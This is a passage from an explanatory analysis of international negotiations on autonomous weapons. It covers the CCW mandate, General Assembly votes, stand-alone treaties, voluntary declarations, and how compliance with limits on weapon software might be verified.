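| Britain | Publicly sought a mandate with broad support; two EU diplomats said it resisted binding rules |
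| France | Favored a "hybrid document," binding in some parts and voluntary in others |
| Germany | Did not push for a binding protocol and preferred the vaguer term "international instrument" |

Under the final decision, the parties will "elaborate" an instrument under the law of war, and the expert group will report in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. But according to Anews, the group can recommend the instrument's legal status, including that it be a binding protocol.

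The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate." Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that it was replaced with "develop." This is probably a translation from French, because *élaborer* can mean either "develop" or "elaborate," and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, used "elaborate" when she described the mandate in English.

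The verb in a mandate matters less than the lack of agreement behind it. In 2019, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it produced a binding treaty. In the CCW, a 2002 mandate to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war did not specify the instrument's legal status, but it led to a binding protocol within a year. By contrast, the parties negotiated on cluster munitions for several years and failed to adopt a protocol in 2011. An ambiguous mandate can therefore lead to a treaty, but only if no party is determined to prevent one.

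*Lowest Common Denominator* (Geith, 2026) finds that states are less likely to make the usual concessions under consensus because several great powers have consistently opposed new rules and weaker states have formed coalitions. In November, supporters of a treaty made the most visible concessions. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Brazil, Austria, Ireland and Belgium softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The United States also accepted a shorter process than it had proposed, and the new mandate is stronger than the one from 2021, under which states only had to consider proposals and possible measures.

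The ICRC regretted the outcome. Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement," although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. She was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how well states followed the convention's existing rules.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no state can veto its resolutions. Its First Committee has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, with 164 votes in favor that year, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025.

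The UN General Assembly's resolutions have become more direct. The 2025 text called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations." The ICRC describes the 2026 text as a call to negotiate an instrument. The resolutions are not binding, and a government can support a general call in New York while resisting a binding mandate in Geneva. The votes are therefore better evidence of broad concern than of how many states would join a treaty.

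The UN General Assembly could also take over the work. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could do the same if a finished text failed in Geneva. Russia has already called it "counterproductive" to discuss the subject in other forums.

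### A treaty outside the convention

States have twice left the CCW process to ban a weapon. After the parties agreed in 1996 to restrict landmines but not ban them, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, and they signed one in December 1997. Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions, which produced a treaty in 2008. In both cases, the supporters did not need the consent of the largest military powers, which mostly stayed out.

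Such treaties can affect states that never join, but their influence is limited. The American company Textron stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, citing weak demand and the political climate, although the United States had not joined the treaty banning them. However, Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, the United States supplied them to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the treaty in 2025.

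An autonomous weapons treaty would probably have less influence on states that don't join than the landmine and cluster bomb treaties have had. Landmines and cluster bombs are distinct products that a bank or an ally can refuse to support, whereas autonomy may be one function in a drone that also has lawful uses. Armies also expect autonomy to become more important, especially under heavy jamming. A treaty among willing states could still ban autonomous weapons that target people, which neither the CCW's July draft nor existing law expressly does. It could also stop members from exporting such weapons. Supporters now have to decide whether those benefits are worth giving up on a text that Russia and the United States might accept in 2028.

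### Voluntary declarations

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They promise measures such as legal reviews, realistic testing, training, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration covers all military AI, including decision-support systems, which the CCW definition would generally leave out. It does not ban any weapon, and Russia and China have not endorsed it. The first version included a promise of human control over nuclear launch decisions, which the United States removed before other states joined.

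The REAIM summits on responsible military AI have a wider audience but have been losing support from the major powers. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. China did not endorse the more detailed document from the Seoul summit in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

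Declarations are quick to write and can spread good testing practices among allies, but they do little to restrain a rival that has not signed or a government that changes its mind. In 2021, Human Rights Watch objected that voluntary measures could prepare the way for widespread use of autonomous weapons. That could happen if governments treated a declaration as a substitute for a treaty, although many of the same measures would help carry out a treaty.

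### Why a limit on software is hard to inspect

Inspectors can count missiles and measure warheads, but they cannot see from the outside whether a drone needs a person's approval before it attacks, because the same drone may be able to work either way. If inspectors examined the software, its owner could replace it after they left. Reading the software might not be enough anyway, because in a modern image-recognition program the rules for telling a tank from a tractor are spread across millions of numbers. Inspectors would also have to test how the program behaves.

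States are unlikely to allow such access, for the same reasons they keep nuclear command systems secret. When Turkey joined the September consensus, it recorded its understanding that the text does not require anyone to share source code or training data.

Observing a weapon in use doesn't reliably show whether it is autonomous either, because remotely controlled and autonomous attacks can look identical, as the Kargu-2 case showed. Jamming provides a clue, because a drone that keeps finding new targets after losing its link must be selecting them itself or following earlier instructions. Investigators can also examine a captured weapon's electronics, but a powerful onboard processor shows only that the drone could select targets itself, not whether it did so in a particular attack.

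### Proposals for checking compliance

The December draft relies on states to check their own compliance. They would review weapons before using them, test them in realistic simulations, and investigate incidents that might involve violations. They could also voluntarily exchange information about their reviews. These steps would help governments that want to comply, but would do little to expose deliberate violations.

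Domestic certification could be a modest addition to a treaty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the United States certify systems before it awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where each system can be trusted and when it is likely to fail. Although the proposal is not meant for treaty verification, treaty members could agree to use the same tests and share a summary of the results without handing over the software. Each member would still have to trust that the others were using the versions they had tested.

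Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a more technical approach in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). A weapon system would record its sensor data and the operator's commands during each attack. The state would keep the recording secret but calculate a short code from it, called a hash, which would change if anyone altered the recording. An international body would store only the hash. If someone later accused the state of an illegal attack, the state could release the recording, and the body would check that its hash matched the stored one.

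This method protects secrets in peacetime and makes the evidence hard to edit afterward. It was designed to show that a person had controlled an attack, but it could also show whether a munition had stayed within its permitted area and time. However, a hash cannot prove that the original recording was genuine or that the state recorded every attack. Munitions that explode would have to transmit their data first. The method would therefore work best for a state that wants to clear itself of a false accusation.

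Inspectors could also check physical limits. A munition with fuel for 20 minutes cannot search for nine hours, whatever its software allows. Negotiators could restrict the endurance or number of certain autonomous weapons, but this would also restrict remotely piloted versions of the same aircraft, and armies would probably resist it.

### Whether a treaty needs inspections

Arms treaties without inspections have a mixed record. No army is known to have widely used the blinding lasers banned in 1995, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for years after joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Inspections do not always prevent cheating, since Syria kept some chemical weapons after joining a treaty that has them. The incentive to cheat seems to matter at least as much. Blinding lasers offered armies little that other weapons did not, while a drone that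 keeps attacking under jamming can be a major advantage.

The need for inspections also depends on the treaty's purpose. Most of the law of war works without them. A state must spare civilians whether or not its enemy does, and courts or other governments judge violations afterward. Limits on where and how long a munition may search could work the same way. They would give commanders and engineers a common rule and make it easier to show that a particular attack was illegal. A treaty meant to keep a rival from acquiring autonomous weapons would need much stronger verification, because a state that gave them up would want to know that its enemy had done the same. The lack of an inspection system is not a good reason to reject the CCW elements, because they mostly regulate how states use these weapons.
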